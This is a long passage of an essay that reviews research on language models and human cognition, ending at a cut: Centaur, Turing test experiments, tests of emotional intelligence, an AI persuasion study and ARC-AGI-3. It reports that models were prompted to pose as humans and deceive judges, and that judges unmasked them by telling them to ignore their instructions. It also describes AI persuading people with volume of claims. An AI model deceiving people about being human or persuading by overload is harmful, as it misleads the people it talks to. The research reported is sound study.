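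In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that copying human thought rarely helps in the long run. He had repeatedly seen researchers build their ideas about how people think into a program, which helped at first. Then progress stalled, and a general method that could use more computing overtook it. Chess programs full of human strategy lost to programs that relied on deep search, and speech programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones. The same happened in Go and computer vision.

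Sutton had two general methods in mind, search and learning. Learning uses the computing to change the program, as AlphaZero's self-play did, so this is not simply a victory for fast calculation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For example, people had designed image networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. His point was fair but has become weaker. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, note that transformers, which have much less of this built in, also work for classifying images. They also warn that a transformer's "attention" has little to do with human attention. The transformer's version averages information from earlier words, with weights that depend on the context.

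### How predicting text picks up human patterns

A language model can acquire human patterns without anyone studying a brain, because what people know, mean and feel affects what they write next. Suppose Anna unwraps a novel from her brother, the same one he gave her last year. "Lovely," she says. "Just what I wanted." The word "pleased" fits much better after "Her brother, who had forgotten, looked" than after "Her mother, who remembered, looked". To see why, a reader has to realise that Anna doesn't mean what she says, that her brother hasn't noticed and that her mother has.

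Suppose, with invented numbers, that both versions are equally common, and that "pleased" comes next in 60 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second. A network that can't tell them apart does best by always giving "pleased" a probability of 35 per cent. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to what came next. If we count only whether the word is "pleased" or something else, this network's penalty averages 0.93 bits. A network that distinguishes the two versions can reduce that to 0.72 bits.

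Over billions of passages, training therefore favours any method that helps the network tell such cases apart. The network might track what each character believes, or it might only register that happier words tend to follow "forgotten" in scenes about presents. Much of the dispute over language models is about which of these they do.

### What language already contains

Lupyan and colleagues think language is unusually good material to learn from because it contains the results of other people's thinking. Very few people could invent number words, but a child who learns to count also learns the idea of exact quantity. Adults without number words have trouble with exact amounts even when everyone around them can count. A vocabulary holds thousands of ready-made abstractions like this. On this view, a network that gets good enough at predicting text will also learn much about the world as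 people see it, including how colours relate and what causes what.

They argue that people depend on language in much the same way. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with working out what others believe. Some people who lose language after a stroke find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. But Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have found that the brain's language areas stay inactive during arithmetic and other tasks without words, and conclude that people use language to communicate thoughts, not to have them. Lupyan and colleagues reply that an adult's language areas may be specialised even though language shaped the rest of the mind earlier.

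The reply is reasonable, but the evidence from deaf children is hard to interpret because a child without a shared language also misses a lot of company and schooling. Lupyan and colleagues propose a cleaner test for machines, comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predict that the networks trained without language would do badly at analogy and at understanding other minds. AlphaZero shows how far a network can get without language in one game, but it doesn't test that prediction.

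### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on what people do in psychology experiments. *Nature* published the final version in July 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The team rewrote 160 experiments as text that follows each participant's session in order, from the instructions to the last key press. The collection contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, mostly from studies of learning and decision-making.

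They started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and left those weights as they were. Next to each table of weights, W, they added two thin tables, L₁ and L₂, so that a layer's output became

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where X is the layer's input and α sets how much the addition counts. L₁ has only eight columns and L₂ only eight rows. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, that adds about 131,000 numbers to 67 million. In all, the team added 0.15 per cent to the size of the model. Only errors in predicting human responses counted in training, which took about five days on a single graphics chip.

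They trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants, then tested it on the rest and on experiments it had not been trained on. The table converts their scores into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to what the person did. The specialised models are formulas that psychologists devised for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
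|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task, extra option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Another test changed the story in a task where people make two choices in a row, from spaceships in the training data to magic carpets. Psychologists use this task to tell whether someone plans ahead or just repeats whatever was rewarded last time. A third test added an option, giving three sources of reward where the most similar training experiment had two, although other training experiments had more than three. The last test was in logic, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data. Centaur improved on Llama there but still predicted poorly.

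Binz and colleagues also let Centaur make its own choices from start to finish. In the two-choice task, some of its runs looked like planning, some like repetition and some like a mixture of the two, as people's do. In another study, people had found it easier to predict other people's moves in simple economic games than those of an artificial player with matched statistics. Centaur showed the same bias, correctly predicting 64 per cent of people's moves and 35 per cent of the artificial player's.

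The team then compared Centaur with brain scans of 94 people doing the two-choice task. Centaur's internal activity predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did, although it was not trained on brain data. But the prediction was most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and the participants were pressing buttons with that hand. The result may largely reflect how well Centaur predicts which button they would press.

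### Prediction without explanation

Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist who refereed the *Nature* paper, said in the New York Times article *Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All* that Centaur was the first model to do all these tasks "just like a human subject". Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, called it "absurd". O'Grady (2025) reports in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* that Bowers's group found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people manage about seven, and would give reaction times of a millisecond when prompted. *Centaur: A model without a theory* concludes that nothing in the model imposes even the most basic limits of the human mind. This is a serious objection, because many human habits of thought are probably ways of coping with a small memory.

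Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur predicts people's next choices well but that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from theirs. This counts against using it in place of human participants.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions at all by altering the text of the four tasks it had predicted best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions but kept the record of play, and when they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. When they removed everything except the list of keys pressed, it still beat the specialised models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate.

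The test with the order to press J is weaker than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a particular person will press, and the record shows that person ignoring the order, so a good model should predict that they will keep ignoring it. Removing the instructions also leaves a lot of information, because the record describes each event and its payoff. The test with only the list of keys is better evidence, because if a model can beat the specialised formulas without any description of the task, beating them doesn't show that it understands the task. But Centaur did predict best with the full text, so it was using some of the meaning. An outside expert told Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme, which seems about right.

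One of Binz and colleagues' own checks supports Liu and Ding. When Centaur had to predict each choice in two experiments without seeing the person's earlier choices, it only matched the specialised models. Much of its advantage in those experiments came from learning each person's habits during the session.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of the two-choice task, without training them on it, and got a fit close to Centaur's. In some comparisons the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. They accuse Centaur's makers of an "ascription fallacy", inferring that a machine that matches human behaviour does so by human means. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, similarly describe Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour "sans cognition". They note that its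 makers first presented it as a unified model of human cognition and toned this down for publication.

But a model that explains nothing by itself can still help people find an explanation. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues used a version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 to generate an explanation of how people were deciding. The resulting rule was to count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. It fit people's choices better than three existing theories but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had not. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. So the researchers replaced the tie-break with a weighted mixture of the two strategies,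 which gave a formula short enough for anyone to read. This change lowered the score on a standard measure of misfit from 181.7 to 71.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates more of this work. AI agents ran fifty choice experiments, using Centaur to simulate 25 participants at a time, and built theories from the results. The study then tested the theories on ten human experiments and reports that such theories can generalise to people.

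### Do the models' insides resemble ours?

Even when people and models behave alike, they may represent a problem differently. Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues therefore compared brain signals from 25 people with the internal activity of eight open models (*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, 2025). Each problem was a row of eight icons with the last one missing and four options to choose from. The 400 problems used eight patterns, such as ABBACDDC. The models were given words instead of pictures.

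The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and tracked eye movements, then averaged the brain's response over the moments when a person's gaze settled on an icon. They measured how much this response differed between each of the 28 possible pairs of patterns. They did the same for each model's activity, using the layer that best separated the patterns, which they chose without looking at the brain data. They then tested whether pairs that differed more in the model also differed more in the brain. At the front of the head, the average correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.16 for signals around the time of the answer and 0.02 for signals at rest. Of all 40,320 ways of matching up the eight patterns, only about 1 per cent did as well as the correct one.

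This likeness didn't depend on solving the problems. People got 83 per cent right and the three largest models 75 to 82 per cent. The average for all eight models was 41 per cent, so the other five must have averaged about 18 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Yet every model correlated positively with the brain signals when averaged over the whole head.

The likeness may not be very abstract either, because some patterns contain more distinct icons than others, and both a brain and a network could register that without grasping the rule. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the brain signal partly follows how long people looked at each icon. The correlation is between averages, and for individual participants it was only 0.19. The study supports a modest likeness in how people and models sort these sequences, but the researchers don't conclude that the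 two reason by the same mechanism.

### Stew on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested whether people and language models make similar mistakes. They gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday problems with two possible answers. In one, the coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. About 79 per cent of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1 per cent did when the problem used stew instead of coffee. In another problem, something is north of Ali, who then turns around. It is still north of Ali, but people were more likely to get this right when the object was a distant city than when it was a painting.

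People answered 71 per cent of the problems correctly. The model most like them, Google's gemma-4-12b, got 61 per cent. Across 22 groups of problems, its confidence in the right answer correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again, which suggests that people weren't just guessing.

To find out what made the model's answers human-like, Studdiford and Lupyan examined its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They changed either the relation in a problem (north to south), which should alter the answer, or an irrelevant object (a painting to a mountain), which should not. They then copied one head's activity from the changed problem into the original to measure how much that head's effect on the answer depended on the relation or on the object.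 When they switched off the heads most sensitive to objects, the model's answers soon stopped resembling people's. Switching off the heads most sensitive to relations reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random.

They conclude that everyday reasoning in people and in models relies heavily on pattern matching. The evidence for the model is good, though switching off the object-sensitive heads also made it less accurate, so some of the lost resemblance may be due to general damage. The conclusion about people rests on an analogy, because they ran no equivalent experiment on human brains. Some of the human mistakes may also be sensible guesses about what the writer meant. If a writer mentions a stew and then says that Ali turned on the stove, most readers will assume the two are connected.

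Still, the study undermines the common argument that language models don't reason because irrelevant wording affects their answers, since by that standard people don't reason either. It also shows that being right and being like a person are different goals. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87 per cent, both well above the human average, but both resembled people less.

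### The sceptical reading

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) accept that language models pick up human patterns but deny that this amounts to reasoning. They focus on abduction, which means inferring a likely explanation from evidence, such as deciding that it has rained because the lawn is wet. When asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention thick oil and a weak battery, then say the battery is more likely. A mechanic might say the same after weighing the causes, but Floridi and colleagues argue that the model only produces words that usually follow such a question, including the verdict. It has no way to check whether the verdict is true, and it tends to offer an explanation even when the right answer would be "I don't know".

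The warning about unchecked explanations is sound. The argument about reasoning is weaker, because "it predicts the next word" describes the network's output, not how it computes the probabilities. Floridi and colleagues explain strong performance by saying that the model has probably met many similar examples. That is often true, but anyone can say it after any success, so it needs a test that could prove it wrong. They offer one by predicting that models will fail on problems with an unfamiliar twist, and they cite the studies of altered letter analogies. In those studies, early models failed, but GPT-4 recovered when it could use code to count. Floridi and colleagues also go too far in claiming that models get no feedback about truth. Training on problems with checkable answers provides some, though it covers mathematics and programming much better than cars.

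### Products of thought without a theory of it

Reverse engineering in Kurzweil's sense requires people to understand human thought before they copy it, and none of this work does. Lupyan and colleagues also describe a language model as reverse engineering the structures behind human thought, but they mean that the network extracts those structures, and nobody has to understand the result. Binz and colleagues could train Centaur without a theory of how people choose, and they had to study its predictions afterwards to get even one short formula from it.

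The training mainly transfers the products of human thought, such as facts, distinctions, explanations and typical choices. It probably also transfers some methods, since people write down their reasoning and a model can learn to continue it. The work on everyday problems suggests that it can transfer habits nobody meant to teach. Knowledge that people never put into words is harder to transfer, which was one of Kapor's reasons for betting against Kurzweil.

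Language models don't learn the way people do. Lupyan and colleagues point out that they take in orders of magnitude more language than any person does. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times the 100 million or so words a child hears by the early teens. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because a child can also see, touch things and ask questions, and is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while the network starts from random weights. But if engineers had discovered how children learn from so little language, they could train models on far less text.

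## The Kapor and Kurzweil wager on conversation

Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, doubted that a machine could learn enough from text to pass for a person. In 2002 he predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000. The money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

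### Kapor's case and Kurzweil's replies

Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show Jeopardy!, because he thought both depended on recalling facts. (IBM's Watson won Jeopardy! nine years later.) He thought open conversation was much harder, because the judge can ask about anything in human experience and how one part of it resembles another. In his view, people who expected a machine to manage this had too low an opinion of human beings.

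Kapor's argument starts from the body. People know how things look, sound, smell, taste and feel, and they talk about it constantly. They also learn by acting on their surroundings, which he considered as important to experience as thinking is. A machine without a body or senses has no such experiences, so he expected a smart judge to expose it by asking about them. Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, answered briefly that machines would have bodies too, real and virtual.

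Kapor and Kurzweil partly agreed about emotion. Kapor wrote that feelings limit what a person can think, and that hormones help regulate feelings in ways science barely understood. Kurzweil replied that the hormone system is far simpler than the network of neurons and carries much less information. But he agreed that emotion is at least as basic as reasoning, and called perceiving it and responding well "the most complex thing that we do". He said it would be the main target of reverse engineering.

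Kapor also pointed out that people are conscious and can reflect on themselves. Kurzweil replied that the bet concerns only performance, and saw no reason why a machine could not build a model of itself.

Kapor's best argument is about tacit knowledge, which people use but can't fully put into words. Kurzweil planned to have machines learn from scanned books. Kapor objected that people learn mainly from experience, which book learning only adds to, and never write down most of what they know about bodies, perception and feelings. He thought a machine taught from books would be an idiot savant, and that a judge would catch it by what it didn't know.

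Kurzweil called this the most compelling of Kapor's arguments and agreed that most experience is not book learning. He expected machines to learn the rest by dealing with people directly and watching them interact online. He also granted that a machine would need a fictional past, which is harder to defend than a real one. It would therefore have to be more intelligent than a person to pass for one.

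### The rules of the bet

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Each trial has three judges and four candidates: one computer and three people, called foils. All four try to seem as human as possible, and they may invent their life stories. Each judge exchanges instant messages with each candidate for two hours, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials. The foils can't use a computer to enhance their intelligence, so they can't ask a chatbot for help.

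A committee of three chooses the judges and foils. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, are two of the members and pick a neutral third.

In a trial, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank (the middle of its three ranks) must equal or beat that of at least two of the three foils.

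A computer can pass the first test and fail the second. In this invented trial, the first two judges think Carol is the machine, and only the third catches the computer:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Alice | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Carol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The computer has fooled two judges, but its median rank beats only Carol's, so it fails the trial. If every judge accuses exactly one candidate and ranks that candidate last, a computer can't meet the rank requirement without fooling two judges. A computer that two judges have caught has a median rank of 1, which is below everyone else's.

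The ranking is therefore the harder test. If the computer imitated a human perfectly, the judges could only guess and rank the candidates at random. The computer would then fool at least two judges 84 per cent of the time but pass both tests only 56 per cent of the time. The rules don't specify how many of the three trials it must pass. A perfect imitation would have a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one trial, but only an 18 per cent chance of passing all three.

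No session under these rules seems to have taken place yet, although Kurzweil or a committee member could call one early by raising the money. When the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil disagreed and expected a long period of dubious claims. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), a forecasting question about the bet, is still open. In an undated snapshot, 524 forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

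### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

The best evidence on how a session might go comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). In each game, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight games, four as the judge and four as the human witness. A later study gave another 205 people from Prolific 15 minutes per game. In all, nearly 500 people took part, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

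Some of the language models received only a short prompt telling them to convince the judge that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received a persona. A preprint, Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gives the wording. The model was to act like a 19-year-old who uses slang, writes very short replies and doesn't know much. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human:

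| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Across both five-minute studies, judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56 per cent of the time. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36 and 38 per cent. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the longer study, so GPT-5 took its place. LLaMa-3.1 is the only language model that can be compared directly across the two time limits. Its score with Prolific judges fell from 65 to 56 per cent, but with about 150 games in each study, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

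Speed did not help the machines here, because Jones and Bergen delayed every message in proportion to its length so that instant replies would not raise suspicion.

### What the judges responded to

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about feelings, opinions, humour or experiences in half. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. When judges explained their choices, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo, or how smoothly the conversation went. The judges who did best typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, but few tried this. Judges also tended to be right when they picked a witness as the human because the witness didn't know something.

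The wins may not show social subtlety. If a judge goes by tone, a machine with the right tone can beat a real person who writes stiffly. So Jones and Bergen go too far when they argue that simple tricks alone can't explain the wins because the machine has to seem more human than the person it is up against. ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games with almost nothing but tricks, and some judges chose it as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

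Jones and Bergen also supplied much of the subtlety themselves. They chose the persona after trying five prompts on seven models, and the models did much worse without instructions on how to seem human. The tone was the same for every judge, so it was not a response to small differences between them. Keeping up a conversation for 15 minutes does take some sensitivity to what the other person writes, but Jones and Bergen did not test how much. An experimenter could do so by changing one detail in a judge's message, such as whether a pet is ill or has just died, and checking whether the reply changes in the right way.

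Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticise the design of the experiment. The players swapped between judging and being judged, earned nothing extra for a correct answer, and got worse at spotting machines as they played more games. In their own stricter test, each player had one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. The judge and the human witness worked together, and both earned a bonus if the judge chose correctly. They report that a language model passed a simple two-minute test but failed this one. The simple test had no human witness to compare with the model and differed in several other ways, so it isn't clear which change explains the different results.

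They also argue that a machine should never win more than half its games, because the best it can do is be indistinguishable from a person, so a higher score means the test is flawed. Jones and Bergen sensibly reply that some people seem more human than others in a short chat, so a machine can seem more human than the average person. But then GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent shows how well it matched the judges' idea of a person, which isn't quite the same as how much it resembled one.

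None of this settles the bet. Its judges would have two hours with each candidate, eight times as long as the longest of these games, and Kapor's side would help choose the judges. Jones and Bergen also call for expert judges and tests lasting an hour or more. But GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are well behind the best models of late 2026, and Kurzweil has three more years.

### Tests of emotional understanding

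Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, measured something closer to what Kurzweil called the most complex human ability. They gave six language models five standard tests. One question describes an unpleasant supervisor leaving Alfonso's workplace and asks what Alfonso is most likely to feel. The best of the five answers is relief. In a harder question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting, and you must choose what to do.

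The models averaged 81 per cent, and the people in the original studies averaged 56 per cent. The models scored higher on every test, by 18 to 30 percentage points. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of the tests, and 467 people took both an original and a new one. Their average scores were almost the same (62 and 63 per cent), though some of the new tests were much easier than the originals and others much harder.

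These scores are good evidence that the models have learned a great deal about emotions. But many of the questions were published years earlier, so they may have been in the models' training data. Several answer keys also follow psychological theories, which a model trained on the textbooks will have learned better than most people have.

Models outscore people in other studies too. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that GPT-4o beat typical human scores on one of the same tests. In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 scored 89 per cent on the German version of a set of questions about social situations in stories, compared with 64 per cent for adults. On the English version, GPT-4 was not reliably better than the older GPT-3.5, which scored 56 per cent. If a model understood the characters, its score shouldn't depend so much on the language.

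A written test also simplifies the task, because its author has already picked out the details that matter and nobody in the story reacts to the answer. Lv, Chen and colleagues therefore tested nine models in two ways in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026). The models answered questions that had correct answers, and they also replied to people describing their troubles. These replies were rated by comparing them in pairs.

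GPT-5 was near the top on the questions but came last of the nine in Chinese conversation and eighth in English. Kimi-k2, a Chinese model, scored lower than GPT-5 on the questions but came first in English conversation. In one case, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner and her husband came home late without a present, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The reply from Doubao, another Chinese model, recognized the contrast and how much it must have hurt. GPT-5's reply acknowledged her feelings briefly, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. This was partly a matter of style, since GPT-5 ranked second in English at helping people manage their emotions.

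All the models did poorly on questions about feelings that people were hiding. None scored above 38 per cent in English, although the best reached 58 per cent in Chinese. In one example, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without giving reasons, and the junior asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the junior felt hurt, while the answer key gives dislike or dissatisfaction. Some people would probably also answer "hurt", but subtlety requires noticing small differences in tone like this one.

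### Persuasion at human speed

Persuasion is a harder test because it measures whether someone's words change what another person thinks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The study covers 18,978 conversations, including some about donating to charity.

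The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Ordinary people managed 4.7, professional canvassers 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2, and elite debaters 8.3. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, the debaters moved people by 9.7 points, still about four points less than the AI.

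The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly their message length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

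So the AI's advantage came mostly from supplying more information faster rather than from reading people better. But the researchers had told the AI to rely on information, so its results don't show how well it could persuade by reading people. Among the human persuaders, those who said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

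But speed doesn't explain everything, because even the slowed-down AI matched experts who had practised for weeks. The AI still wrote more, roughly 350 words per conversation to the debaters' 280, because the limits applied to each message and its conversations lasted longer. The coached debaters had the same effect as the AI with less than half as many claims, fewer than five per conversation judging by the reported increase. They may have chosen better claims for the person they were talking to, or each extra claim may add less than the one before.

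In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. People also rated the AI as more empathetic, though someone who has just decided to give may rate the whole conversation more highly. The researchers didn't test a slowed-down AI here, so we can't tell how much of this lead came from speed.

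The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect was by then too small to detect, as were both effects on donations. Everyone in these experiments was talking to a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not hold against a persuader whom the listener already knows and trusts.

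### What people don't write down

Kapor expected his argument about tacit knowledge to hold up best when a judge asked a machine about human experience. In Jones and Bergen's games, however, such questions were among the least effective ways to expose a machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. People may be unable to put all of such an experience into words, but they have written down enough for a machine to talk about it convincingly for 15 minutes.

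Kurzweil conceded more to Kapor than he needed to. He agreed that machines could not learn enough from books alone, and he expected them to need bodies and a lot of contact with people. The models that fooled the judges had no bodies and had learned mostly from text, and nobody had reverse engineered human emotion to build them.

Kapor's choice of test also has a problem. If people can't put some knowledge into words, a human foil can't type it to a judge. That knowledge can only show indirectly, in answers to questions that people rarely write about. For example, a judge could ask which fingers you use to get a coin out of a tight pocket, and in what order. A foil who doesn't know can reach into a pocket and find out, but a machine without hands has to guess. Two hours leaves time for dozens of questions like this, and if Kapor wins, they may be the reason.

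The bet does not test touch or movement. A model can explain how to ride a bicycle without being able to ride one, and no typed conversation will show whether it can. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review comparing brains with neural networks, describes an "embodied Turing test", in which a machine must act in the physical world as skilfully as a living creature. This would be a much fairer test of Kapor's point about bodies.

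Lived history is harder to judge. The students in San Diego could ask about campus slang and the best places for lunch, and they spotted the machines more often than the Prolific players did. But they did better with nearly every kind of question, so shared experience may not be the reason. A language model can keep track of a two-hour conversation and avoid contradicting itself, but its invented school or street may not match what a judge knows about the real place. Shared history matters even more between friends, who can ask about things that happened to them both. The bet won't test this, because its rules require judges and foils who don't know each other.

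## Learning unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

Most questions in a typed conversation concern things people have already written about, which suits a machine that learned from text. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026, removes much of that advantage. Every game is original, contains no words or familiar symbols, and comes with no stated rules or goal. The player has to try things, see what changes, work out what counts as winning, and then win. This tests suppleness more directly than chess or conversation does, and the best AI models did very badly at first.

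### Intelligence as efficient learning

The games come from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or hand-written rules. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the learner starts with and how much practice it gets. Deep Blue had hardly any intelligence by that definition, because it never acquired a skill.

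With the paper, Chollet released a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are analogies, much like Copycat's letter strings. People spend about 30 seconds on each.

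*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduces the games, recounts how machines did on the earlier puzzles. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent by brute force, trying combinations of ready-made operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did badly even as they grew much larger, and improved only when developers got them to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with puzzles that need several steps and take people about five minutes. Machines can now solve nearly all the puzzles in both sets. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, at 98.5 per cent on the first and 95.8 per cent on the second.

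Some of that progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The puzzles have checkable answers, so a developer can have a model invent millions of similar ones, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation suspects that this has happened, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given a puzzle as bare numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colours. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but not that the model had memorised any answers.

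### Why the games count actions

An ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. Random play sometimes completes the first, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win and that its reply will carry over to the next turn.

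Nothing on the screen in an ARC-AGI-3 game moves until the player acts, and the score depends on the number of actions, not on time or computation. Players can think for as long as they like between moves, so a machine does not score higher by doing the same thinking faster.

A program can't use fast calculation to try a million moves in the game itself, because each of them would count. Once it has a correct model of the rules, though, it can try a million moves in simulation without any of them counting, much as Deep Blue did. Speed helps far less in learning the rules, because the program can get information about them only by acting in the game. In a preview contest in 2025, the two leading entries tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. The better one scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games.

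For each level, the score compares the number of actions the machine took, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1 per cent. In official runs it would actually score nothing, because the foundation stops a machine that has used five times the baseline, so the lowest score for a finished level is 4 per cent. (The formula as printed in the paper squares the 1.15 as well, but the text puts the limit for a level at 115 per cent.)

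Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, and add up to 15. Suppose a machine matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, which earns it 0.25 of that level's weight, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47 per cent. The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, so doing very well on the early levels can't make up for missing the last one. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

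### Who the human baseline is

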